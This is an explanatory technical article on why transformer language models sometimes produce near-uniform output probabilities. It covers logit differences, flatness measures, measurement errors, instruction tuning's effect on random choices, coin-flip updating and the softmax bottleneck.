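# Why transformer language models sometimes give near-uniform output probabilities, and how the cause is traced

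## What a near-uniform output is and how to measure it

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Usually a few continuations get nearly all of the probability. Sometimes the relevant continuations get almost equal probabilities instead, and the output is called near-uniform, or flat. These continuations might be the letters A, B, C and D after a multiple-choice question, two names that could each finish a sentence, or "heads" and "tails" after a request to flip a coin. A flat output can occur because nothing inside the model favoured one option, because something did but a later step weakened its effect, or occasionally because the options really are equally likely. The probabilities can look the same in all three cases, so finding the cause requires examining the computation that produced them.

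Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Most of the methods for tracing a near-uniform output to its cause come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a network's weights and internal activity to try to work out what it computes.

### The parts of a transformer

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use because it is small and open, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 Small, and this vector starts the residual stream at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original token vector and the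 outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, where it stays unless a later layer adds its negative.

A layer has two blocks, and the first contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head carries information from one token position to another. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of a head at position i as a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

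head(i) = Σ_j a_ij · x_j W_V W_O

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im), where s_ij = (x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K) / √d_h

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j as the layer receives it, the four W's are learned matrices, and d_h is the width of the head. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K produce the scores s_ij, which determine how much weight each position gets. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so a head that gives more to one position gives less to the others. The value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O determine what a position contributes once it has that weight. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two pairs of matrices are separable, so one can freeze a head's attention weights and study what it copies, or study the weights alone.

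The second block is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position alone:

MLP(x) = g(x W_in) W_out

The non-linear function g acts on each entry separately. Each entry of g(x W_in) is a neuron, and each neuron adds a fixed vector, its row of W_out, to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U. The result is one score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

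l = N(x) W_U, where N(x) = ((x − mean(x)) / σ(x)) ⊙ γ + β

In this formula σ(x) is the standard deviation of the entries of x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. This version is LayerNorm. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(l_i) / Σ_v exp(l_v)

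The residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so a logit is also a sum, with one term for each head, each MLP and the original token vector. The normalisation divisor σ(x) depends on all the terms together, but the split is exact if σ(x) is held at its actual value.

### Logit differences and the two ways to a flat output

Dividing one probability by another removes the sum in the denominator:

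p_i / p_j = exp(l_i − l_j)

The ratio of two candidate tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. Adding 5 to every logit changes no probability, and raising the logit of a third token lowers both probabilities by the same factor. A difference of 0.1 gives a ratio of 1.11, 1 gives 2.72, and 3 gives about 20. The difference is also the log-odds between the two tokens, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) uses it to measure a model's confidence in one name over another in sentences that mention two people.

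A logit difference can be small for two reasons, and the output formula shows both. Let u_i be the column of W_U that belongs to token i. Leaving out the learned bias β, the difference between two logits is

l_i − l_j = ((x − mean(x)) ⊙ γ) · (u_i − u_j) / σ(x)

The vector u_i − u_j is the direction in the residual stream that separates the two candidates. If the heads and MLPs added little along this direction, or added amounts that cancelled, the numerator is close to zero and the candidates get nearly equal probabilities. The numerator can also be of ordinary size while σ(x) is large, because the stream has large components unrelated to the candidates. Every logit difference in the vocabulary then shrinks by the same factor, which flattens the whole distribution without changing the ranking of the tokens.

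Softmax over four candidates with logits 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9 gives probabilities of 0.276, 0.249, 0.249 and 0.226, which most people would call flat. Multiplying the logits by ten, to 21, 20, 20 and 19, changes the probabilities to 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07 but leaves the order of the candidates and the relative sizes of the gaps between logits unchanged. Someone who sees only the first set of probabilities cannot tell whether the model barely separated the candidates or separated them by a full unit and then divided the logits by ten.

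The probability held by the rest of the vocabulary helps distinguish candidates whose logits lack separation from candidates whose logits were separated and then scaled down. Dividing all the logits by ten also divides the candidates' lead over every other token by ten. Suppose, in a toy version of GPT-2's vocabulary, that four candidates have logits 21, 20, 20 and 19 and the other 50,253 tokens all have logit 0. The candidates together hold 99.998% of the probability. After the division they are nearly equal, but together they hold only 0.06%, because fifty thousand tokens with a logit of 0 have far more total probability than four with logits of about 2. For the four to be nearly equal after the division and still hold 90%, their logits would have to exceed the others by about 116 before it. In a real model the other logits vary, and the sum of their exponentials changes a lot from prompt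 to prompt. Even so, when nearly equal candidates hold nearly all the probability, missing separation is a much better explanation than a drastic scaling-down.

Recording logits as well as probabilities is useful. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, uses both. Logits clearly show when part of the model pushes a particular answer down, which can be hard to see in the probabilities because a tiny probability and an even smaller one both look like zero. Probabilities help to distinguish a change specific to the candidates from a drift across the whole vocabulary, since raising every logit by the same amount changes no probability.

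### Measures of flatness

All the measures start from a candidate set, the k tokens among which the output is supposed to be flat. The candidate mass is the total probability of these tokens:

M = Σ_i p_i, summed over the candidates

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, introduced this quantity as the "probability mass on answer choices". A candidate's share is its probability divided by the mass, q_i = p_i / M. The shares add up to 1, and one gets the same numbers by applying softmax to the candidates' logits alone. Their entropy, with natural logarithms, is

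H = −Σ_i q_i log q_i

It is 0 when one candidate has everything and log k when all are equal, so the normalised entropy H / log k runs from 0 to 1 whatever the number of candidates. The divergence from uniform is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, here between the shares and an even split:

D = Σ_i q_i log(k q_i) = log k − H

The exponential of the entropy, exp(H), is often the easiest of these measures to picture because it is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. The values of the measures for the two sets of logits above are given below.

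| | Logits 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 | Logits 21, 20, 20, 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate shares | 0.276, 0.249, 0.249, 0.226 | 0.534, 0.197, 0.197, 0.072 |
| Log-odds, first against second | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.384 | 1.164 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.998 | 0.840 |
| Effective number of options | 3.99 | 3.20 |
| Divergence from uniform (nats) | 0.0025 | 0.222 |

The table omits the candidate mass because the four logits do not determine it. In the flat case, their exponentials add up to 29.6. If the exponentials of all the other tokens' logits add up to 3.3, the mass is 0.90 and the four probabilities are 0.248, 0.224, 0.224 and 0.203. If they add up to 2,933, the mass is 0.01 and each candidate has a probability of about 0.0025. The flat column is the same in both cases.

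Normalised entropy can be high even when one candidate is clearly favoured. In the right-hand column it is 0.84, yet the leading candidate has more than half of the total and is over seven times as likely as the last. With two candidates, a 60–40 split has a normalised entropy of 0.97 and a 70–30 split has 0.88. This happens because entropy changes only to second order near its maximum. When logit differences are small, the divergence from uniform is about half the variance of the candidates' logits. For example, logits of 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9 have a variance of 0.005 and a divergence of 0.0025. Making the differences ten times larger multiplies the variance by a hundred, and the divergence in the table rises almost ninetyfold. Any cut-off for "near-uniform" is a convention, and a cut-off of 0.95 or 0.9 on the entropy scale lets in outputs with a clear favourite. Reporting the largest log-odds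 alongside the entropy avoids most of this problem.

Entropy also doesn't show which candidates are tied. Shares of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 have a normalised entropy of 0.5, even though the model has ruled out two options and is evenly split between the other two. An analyst who checks the shares can narrow the candidate set to the tied pair and ask a more specific question.

The probabilities should come from the model's own logits, before any sampling settings change them. Text-generation programs usually divide the logits by a number called the temperature, and a temperature of 10 turns the right-hand column of the table into the left-hand one without any change in the model. Many also discard unlikely tokens and rescale the rest. *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon* (Yang and Holtzman, 2025) does this deliberately, keeping only the most likely tokens, up to 90% of the probability,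 and computing exponentiated entropy over what remains. Llama-3-70B, a base model, had about 12 effective options per step, and its instruction-tuned version (the same model after further training to follow instructions) had about 1.2. These figures describe the truncated vocabulary over whole generated texts, not a candidate set at a single position, but they give an idea of how unusual a flat step is in a tuned model.

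### Uniform over the vocabulary, uniform over the candidates, and token frequencies

People say that a model "doesn't know" or has "gone uniform" in quite different situations. If the output were uniform over the whole vocabulary, each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have a probability of 0.00002. The entropy would be 10.8 nats, and any four candidate tokens would together hold 0.008% of the probability. A distribution approaches this limit as its logits shrink towards zero. It would be a poor guess about ordinary text, where some tokens are thousands of times more common than others.

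A model's output can be uniform over a set of candidate tokens even when its entropy over the whole vocabulary is very low. If A, B, C and D hold 99.9% of the probability in equal parts, the entropy over the vocabulary is only about 1.4 nats, and more than fifty thousand other tokens share the remaining 0.1%. The output is almost certain to be one of the four letters, but each letter is equally likely. Most of the cases that people want explained are of this type.

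A fallback to the unigram distribution, which gives each token its frequency in the training text regardless of context, is a different case. Training penalises a model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If a model had to give the same output everywhere, its average loss would be −Σ_v f_v log p_v, where f_v is the frequency of token v and p_v is the probability the model gives it. This loss is lowest when p_v = f_v for every token, so the best guess without any information about the context is the token frequencies rather than equal probabilities. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, neural networks' predictions often approach a constant, which is often close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*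 (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence for language models. It found that in Pythia 410M, a small open model with public training data, higher-entropy outputs tend to be closer to the unigram distribution. It also identified neurons that shift the logits along a direction corresponding to token frequency.

Such a fallback looks flat over the candidates only if they are about equally common in the training text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that " A" is ten times as frequent as " D", because it is also an English word, and that " B" and " C" are each twice as frequent as " D". The unigram shares are then 0.67, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.07, with a normalised entropy of 0.71. A model in this state favours A without having compared the answers. If the candidates were two equally common first names, the same fallback would give them equal shares, and those shares alone would not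 distinguish it from other causes of a tie. An analyst can detect the fallback by comparing the entire output with the unigram distribution, not just the few tokens of interest. If common words such as " the" rank highest, the model has failed to predict the format of the answer as well as its content.

There are fallbacks in between. Elhage and colleagues note that a transformer with no layers can at best predict each token from the one before it, and that this direct path from input to output survives in every larger model. After a colon, a model that relied on this path would give each token a probability matching how often it follows a colon. The best constant guess also depends on the training data. For a network trained only on four-option questions with a balanced answer key, it would be 25% for each letter. Equal probabilities across the answer letters can therefore be a fallback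 in which the model recognised the kind of question and used nothing else.

### Measuring errors

The most common error is to compute shares without checking the mass. Shares always add up to 1, even when the candidates' combined probability is one in a million, and at that level their ratios may reflect little more than leftover frequency effects. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how the mass depends on the prompt. On MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions, the average mass was 0% when the prompt contained neither the question nor the options, and 67% when it contained only the options. Accuracy was close to guessing in both conditions, at 24% and 30%. Adding the question to the options raised the mass by another 3 percentage points and accuracy by 12. Including the options therefore concentrated probability on the candidates, and adding the question mostly changed how that probability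 was divided among them. When the prompt labelled the options with letters and included one worked example, the mass was close to 100% in all six models.

Mass and flatness can move in opposite directions. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) reports that instruction tuning raises the total probability of the relevant options but lowers the entropy of the output too far. Comparing a base model with its tuned version on shares alone would miss the rise in total probability. High mass also doesn't guarantee a good answer. In two of the models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, prompts that gave higher mass on MMLU tended to give lower accuracy.

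Some of the probability outside the candidate set may belong to other wordings of the candidates. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) observed in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" split the probability of one answer, so a listed option can look weak because part of its probability is on an unlisted synonym. Wiegreffe and colleagues showed that this cannot change the top candidate if the probability outside the candidate set is smaller than the gap between the top two candidates. In their example, one option has 0.55 and the next has 0.35, so the remaining 0.10 could not close the gap of 0.20 even if all of it belonged to the runner-up.

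Near-uniform outputs almost never meet this condition because the gaps between their shares are so small. For the shares 0.276, 0.249, 0.249 and 0.226, the mass would have to exceed about 97.5% to rule out that synonyms decide the order. For the sharper set, 75% is enough. To correct for options that are common regardless of the question, Holtzman and colleagues propose dividing each option's probability by its probability without the question. This can improve the choice of an answer, but the resulting scores are not probabilities and can exceed 1, so they don't show how flat the model's output is.

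A more mechanical mistake is to ignore the space in front of a word. Most tokenisers attach the space to the word that follows, so "D" and " D" are separate vocabulary entries with separate logits. In Llama 3.1 their token IDs are 35 and 423. If the prompt ends in "Answer:" without a space, the natural next token is " D", and the model gives little probability to the four bare letters. Their shares of that small probability might be nearly equal even when " D" has a probability of 0.9. Listing the ten most probable tokens quickly shows whether the candidates are among them.

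The placement of the space before the answer letter affects results even when it is consistent. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared two correct set-ups across 15 models, one in which the prompt ends with the space and the bare letter follows, and one in which the prompt ends with the colon and the space is part of the letter's token. With the space attached to the letter, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU rose from 61.5% to 63.9%, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 2.58 to 0.50 percentage points. The largest change in accuracy was more than 11 points, in Qwen 2.5 72B on another benchmark. The top two models on MMLU also swapped places, with Qwen 2.5 72B replacing Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in first. These results don't measure flatness directly, but the calibration figures depend on the shares, so shares from the two set-ups are not interchangeable,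 and any claim that an output is flat should specify which tokens it covers. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't have this problem when the labels are numbers, because its tokeniser separates the space from the digit in both set-ups.

Candidates that consist of several tokens need a different calculation. The probability of such a candidate is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given the pieces before it:

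P(y_1 y_2 … y_n) = P(y_1) · P(y_2 | y_1) · … · P(y_n | y_1 … y_{n−1})

Elhage and colleagues mention that a tokeniser may keep " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without it into "R" and "alph". Suppose that it also splits "Robin" into "R" and "obin", and that someone compares the two names by their first tokens. The names will tie exactly because they share that token, so the tie doesn't show that the model finds them equally likely. If "R" has a probability of 0.30 and is followed by "alph" with probability 0.90 and "obin" with probability 0.05, multiplying gives the names' real probabilities, 0.27 and 0.015. Longer candidates tend to have lower probabilities under this method because more factors below 1 are multiplied. Also, if one candidate is the beginning of another, as "New York" is of "New York City", the shorter one's probability includes the longer one's.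 Wiegreffe and colleagues exclude such pairs because otherwise the candidate mass could exceed 1. For studying a model's internals, it is simplest to choose prompts in which each candidate is a different single token, so that one set of logits at one position contains the whole comparison.

The last common error is averaging over many prompts, which can make confident outputs look uniform. Suppose that on each of four questions the model gives 0.97 to one letter and 0.01 to each of the others, with a different letter in the lead every time. Each letter's average share is 0.25, so the normalised entropy of the averages is exactly 1, although that of each single output is 0.12. An accurate model on a benchmark with a balanced answer key will always show this pattern, even though its individual outputs are far from uniform. Because entropy is concave, the entropy of the averaged distribution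 is never lower than the average of the individual entropies, and the gap between the two shows how much the outputs differ from one prompt to the next. Yang and Holtzman avoid the problem by computing the entropy at each step of each generated text before they average. Averaging log-odds can cause a similar error. If A is right on half of the prompts and B on the other half, the mean log-odds of A against B can be zero even when the model is confident on every prompt. Measuring the right answer against the wrong one, or taking absolute values before averaging, prevents this cancellation. Averaged entropies can also mislead, since a mean of 0.56 may come from moderately uncertain outputs or from an even mixture of outputs at 0.12 and at 1. A histogram of the values for single prompts distinguishes these cases and shows which prompts are worth tracing through the model.

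## Checking whether a flat output is the correct one

A near-uniform output may be correct. If a text can continue in several equally likely ways, equal probabilities are the best prediction, and the question is how the model computed them. It therefore makes sense to work out the correct distribution before looking for a component that failed to raise the probability of one continuation.

### Why training can lead to equal probabilities

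Pretraining minimises the average of −log p, known as cross-entropy. The reasoning that makes the unigram distribution the best guess without any context also applies to each context separately. Let t_v be the fraction of the time that token v follows a given context. The expected loss there is

L = −Σ_v t_v log p_v = H(t) + D(t ‖ p)

The expected cross-entropy loss is L = H(t) + D(t ‖ p), where t is the true next-token distribution and p is the model's output distribution. H(t) is the entropy of t and does not depend on the model. D(t ‖ p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between t and p, and it is zero only when they are equal. The derivative of L with respect to the logit of token v is p_v − t_v, so gradient descent raises the logits of tokens whose probabilities are too low and lowers the logits of tokens whose probabilities are too high. The gradient is zero when the two distributions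 match.

If A, B, C and D each follow a context a quarter of the time, equal probabilities give the lowest average loss, log 4, or 1.39 nats. Putting 0.97 on one letter and 0.01 on each of the others raises the loss to 3.46, but a milder preference of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 raises it by only 0.05, to 1.44. Because the loss changes so little near the optimum, training pushes only weakly towards exact uniformity there, and a small leftover preference in a trained model is unsurprising.

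The same loss can also produce a flat output that is wrong. Suppose the next token is A in half of a set of texts and B in the other half, and a clue several sentences earlier determines which. A model that never uses the clue does best by giving each token a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 nats, while a model that uses it could get close to zero. The first model's flat output is the best one given the information that reaches the end of its computation, even though the prompt contained enough to identify the correct token.

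### Othello-GPT

Nobody knows the true next-token distribution of natural text, so researchers use artificial data. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on the board game Othello. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It received only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. The main training set had 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. Because strategy doesn't make one legal move more likely than another in these games, a good prediction spreads its probability over all the legal moves and gives almost none to the rest.

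On games held out from training, the model's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. For a version trained on about 112,000 championship games, the rate was 5.17%. A flat output would be wrong for that version even if it covered only legal moves, because strong players choose some legal moves more often than others.

These figures measure legality rather than uniformity, so a model that always gave 0.9 to one legal move would also have an error rate of zero. How uniform the target is also depends on how the games were generated. Li and colleagues describe sampling uniformly from the leaves of the game tree, which are completed games. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a later analysis of the same model, instead describes the valid moves as uniformly chosen. If one of two legal moves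 leads to three times as many possible completed games as the other, the correct prediction is 75–25 when sampling completed games and 50–50 when sampling moves. The first move avoids this problem because its four options are mirror images of one another, so each should get 25% under either method.

Li and colleagues also trained a model on games that never opened with C5, one of those four moves. That model's first prediction should give each of the other three moves a probability of one third and C5 a probability of zero, even though C5 is legal. Its error rate on later moves was 0.02%, nearly as low as the earlier model's. The correct flat output therefore depends on the training data, not just the rules of the game.

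Othello-GPT does a lot of computation to produce a flat output. Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to recover the state of each square. After the seventh layer, a non-linear probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, against about 26% for a network with random weights. They then edited the activations so that the probe gave a different colour for one square, and the predicted moves shifted towards those legal on the altered board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they also learned the board layout. Such a model can give ten squares nearly equal probabilities because it has worked out that those ten are playable, though someone who saw only the probabilities might conclude that it had no information.

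### Asking a model for a random choice

In natural language, a flat output isn't guaranteed to be correct even when the prompt asks for randomness, because people wrote the training text and people don't choose evenly. In four pooled studies that asked people to name a digit from 0 to 9, 28.4% of 1,770 respondents said 7, according to a summary in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026). The correct output therefore depends on what the model is meant to imitate. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model imitating a fair coin should give "heads" and "tails" equal probability, while a model imitating people producing coin flips needs a more complicated rule. Training with cross-entropy on human text rewards imitating people.

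Instruction-tuned models usually give outputs that are far from uniform. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for uniform random choices, using 200 separate calls for each format at temperature 1. It answered 42 in 78% of calls for a whole number from 1 to 100, 7 in 97% of calls for one from 1 to 10, "heads" in 85% of coin flips, and G in 47% of calls for a letter. Only 15 of the numbers from 1 to 100 appeared, while 200 draws from a uniform source would produce about 87 of them. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model never gave it, but it gave 37 in 52% of calls. Five other tuned models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also concentrated on a favoured number between 1 and 100.

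Stating the desired probabilities moved GPT-4o's output further from them. When told to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A in all 200 calls, and with the probabilities swapped it answered B in all 200. The correct log-odds for a 70–30 split are 0.85, but the measured log-odds were 6.5 without the instruction and 14.75 with it.

Jang and colleagues also asked the model to write the distribution down, either as a list of 20 examples or as a set of probabilities. The total variation distance from the target, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal, fell from 0.52 to 0.03. Since the prompts stated the targets, the model could do well by restating them. A harder comparison used public-opinion surveys whose results the prompt didn't give. For these surveys, the distance was 0.22 for a written description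 and 0.46 for pooled single answers. A model can evidently have information about a distribution that doesn't shape its next-token probabilities.

### How instruction tuning changes uniformity

Counting sampled answers gives only a rough estimate of their probabilities. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) used 75,600 calls to six models, but only 100 for each combination of model, language, range and temperature, which is too few to measure a probability of 1% with any precision. Ansari instead computed the probability of every whole number from 1 to N directly. The calculation adds the probabilities of the versions with and without a leading space, and multiplies by the probability that the model then stops. Without the stopping probability, the result for "1" would also include answers that begin with 1, such as "17".

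The study covered 18 lines of open models and number ranges up to 100. In all 15 lines where both the base model and its tuned version gave usable answers, the tuned version was less uniform. A few of the pairs for numbers from 1 to 30 are below, with normalised entropies calculated from Ansari's figures.

| Model | Distance from uniform, base | Distance from uniform, tuned | Normalised entropy, base | Normalised entropy, tuned |
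|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 0.991 | 0.763 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 0.988 | 0.550 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 0.985 | 0.001 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 0.983 | 0.939 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.498 | 0.739 | 0.803 | 0.545 |

The base version of OLMo-2-7B gave a real near-uniform output. Its candidate mass, the total probability on the candidate numbers, was 0.995, and its most likely number had a probability of 0.045, against 0.033 for an even split. Mistral-7B's base model had an even smaller distance from uniform, 0.061, but Ansari excluded it because its candidate mass was 0.027.

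Base models' probabilities were not perfectly even, with 1 and N getting only 30 to 60% as much as the average number between them. Tuning removed almost all of the probability remaining on 1 and N. Tuned models also avoided multiples of ten, unlike base models. Apart from these patterns, a base model's probabilities were a poor predictor of which number would get the most probability after tuning. Gemma-3-4B gave 17 slightly less than an even share before tuning and 0.9996 after it. Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 the highest probability before tuning, but gave 15 a probability of 0.993 after it.

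The sampling settings don't explain the result. At temperature 1, keeping only the most likely tokens that make up 95% of the probability increased the distance from uniform by a median of only 0.035. The prompts are a weaker point in the design, because base models saw two worked examples and then continued a text, while tuned models saw a chat message and the start of an answer. No model had more than 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the results come from one English prompt.

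To remove the difference in prompts, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and added varying fractions of the difference between the tuned and base weights to the base model. They did this for two model lines. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance from five target distributions rose from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. The corresponding distances for OLMo-2-7B were 0.236, 0.317 and 0.410. Further training alone doesn't explain the increase, since a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens, largely code, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than its base model. Jang and colleagues also found that OLMo-2's distance grew at each of its three tuning stages, but each stage started from the result of the previous one, so these figures don't isolate the effect of any single stage.

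Prompt wording can also narrow a base model's output. Yang and Holtzman found that a base model's effective number of options falls faster when it continues an opening typical of tuned models than when it continues its own text. They interpret this to mean that tuning mostly steers a model towards narrow continuations that the base model already contains.

A nearly even split is common when a base model is asked for an arbitrary choice, so a flat output there is unsurprising. After tuning, a model often strongly favours one option even when it has nothing to decide between them, so a lack of evidence does not by itself explain a flat output. The explanation has to be more specific, such as balanced evidence, contributions that cancel, or a step that shrinks the logits. This inference is safest for numbers, letters and coin flips, because those are the cases that have been measured. If the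 base model is public, running the same text through it shows whether the flatness was there before tuning.

### Coin flips and evidence in the prompt

A model's probabilities can start out lopsided and still respond sensibly to evidence. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked several open models for a coin flip in 50 wordings, and every model favoured heads. Stating in the prompt that the coin was biased had little effect on base models, which still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%. Tuned models matched the stated bias somewhat better, especially for coins that always landed the same way.

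Showing the models actual flips worked better than describing the coin. With Llama-3.1-8B and its tuned version, three flips in the prompt already brought the output noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, although a hundred flips didn't close the gap completely. Gupta and colleagues compared the outputs with Bayes' rule, which for coin flips has a simple form:

P(heads) = (α + k) / (α + β + n)

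Here k is the number of heads in n flips, and α and β act as counts of imaginary heads and tails that the model saw before the first flip. Most models' outputs followed the general form of this rule, especially when the rule gave older flips somewhat less weight than recent ones. The errors came mainly from the models' initial estimates, before they had seen any flips.

A model can also give a flat output when a prior in favour of heads cancels evidence in favour of tails. Suppose α is 7 and β is 3, so the model starts at 70% heads. After two heads and six tails, the formula gives 9/18, exactly even, which looks as if the model had no preference. A model with α and β both equal to 1 would give heads only 30% after the same flips.

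Equal counts don't always justify equal probabilities. The sequence heads, tails, heads, tails has two of each, but its order suggests what comes next. Suppose that strict alternation starts out a thousand times less likely than a fair coin, which produces any particular sequence of n flips with probability 1/2ⁿ. Averaged over these two hypotheses, the probability of the next flip in the pattern should be about 0.52 after five alternating flips, 0.75 after ten, and more than 0.999 after twenty. Bigelow and colleagues observed a similar change in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, which went from random-looking flips to repeating a pattern as the prompt showed more of it. They took this sharp change as a sign that the models settle on one hypothesis instead of averaging over several, although the averaged probabilities above also rise quickly.

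Examples don't help every model. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's distance from a fair coin was 0.485 with 20 shuffled examples in its prompt and 0.475 without them. Gupta and colleagues used smaller models and presented the flips as text to continue, so the two results don't directly conflict, but they show that evidence has to be presented to a model in more than one form.

### Training a model to be uniform

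Further fine-tuning can reverse the concentration in tuned models' outputs. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models by minimising cross-entropy against a chosen distribution instead of a single correct answer. For random numbers from 1 to 10, the target was 10% each. The entropy of 1,000 sampled answers, which can be at most 2.30 nats (ln 10), rose from 1.16 to 2.28 in Gemma-7B, from 1.07 to 2.29 in Llama-2-13B and from 1.88 to 2.30 in Mistral-7B. The method changed less than 0.1% of the models' parameters.

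The effect carried over to other requests. Llama-2 trained on the ranges 1 to 10 and 1 to 100 was also nearly uniform from 1 to 45. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues used six kinds of request, including fruits, African countries and occupations. They trained on five and measured the sixth, and entropy rose in all three models. Training on the request itself still worked clearly better for fruits and countries. After such training, a flat distribution over answers to "pick a fruit at random" is something the model learned to produce, so it would be a mistake to search for missing information as the cause.

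### When one vector cannot make a set equal

These experiments involved sets of fairly similar tokens. For some other sets, a transformer's last step makes an even split impossible, whatever the earlier layers compute. The logit of token i is h · u_i, where h is the residual stream after final normalisation and u_i is the token's column of the unembedding. All the logits at a position use the same h, so any linear relation among several tokens' columns also holds among their logits.

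*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* illustrates this with king, queen, man and woman. That 2023 paper describes their output vectors as forming a parallelogram, and summarises work by Chang and McCallum (2022) that generalises the example. In a perfect parallelogram, the step from man to king equals the step from woman to queen:

u_king − u_man = u_queen − u_woman

Taking the dot product with h and rearranging gives

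l_king + l_woman = l_queen + l_man

Suppose a sentence about a dispute between a king and a woman breaks off just before naming the winner. The right output might be 50% for "king" and 50% for "woman". If both words have a logit of 10, the logits of "queen" and "man" must add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more. By the same relation, the product of the probabilities of "king" and "woman" equals that of "queen" and "man". When "king" and "woman" are equally likely, "queen" and "man" must therefore have at least as much combined probability as "king" and "woman".

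In a two-dimensional example, let the vectors be (1, 1) for king, (1, −1) for queen, (−1, 1) for man and (−1, −1) for woman. With h = (3, 0), "king" and "queen" each get 49.9%, since they lie on the same side of the parallelogram. With h = (3, 3), "king" gets more than 99%. But "king" and "woman" are at opposite corners, so no h gives both more than 25%. The lowest average loss on the sentence about the dispute comes from h = (0, 0), which gives all four words 25%. The output is then flatter than it should be, even if the earlier layers had narrowed the options to two words.

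This is a small case of the softmax bottleneck, a limit that *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) introduced. The true log-probabilities form a matrix A, with one row for each context and one column for each token. As *Sigsoftmax* (2018) restates the theorem, if h has length d and d < rank(A) − 1, a model with an ordinary softmax output must be wrong in at least one context. In GPT-2 Small, d is 768, so the matrix of the model's own log-probabilities has rank at most 769, although it has 50,257 columns. The theorem doesn't show which contexts have errors or how large those errors are.

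One of the two kinds of reply is to change the output layer. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* proposes averaging several softmax distributions, which would solve the example because one distribution can favour "king" and another "woman". *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) applies a learned increasing function to the logits. This can raise the rank, but all tokens share the function, so their order doesn't change and "queen" or "man" would still be at least as likely as the tied pair.

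The other reply is that the limit may matter little in practice. Real word vectors form only approximate parallelograms, and with hundreds of dimensions the model has many ways to separate four words. As long as the vectors of k candidates have no exact linear relation of this kind, some h makes their logits equal. Keeping every other token's logit below theirs is harder, but the near-uniform numbers in Ansari's base models and in the models of Zhang and colleagues show that models can do this for sets of ten or thirty candidates. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the bottleneck as a partial limit in practice.

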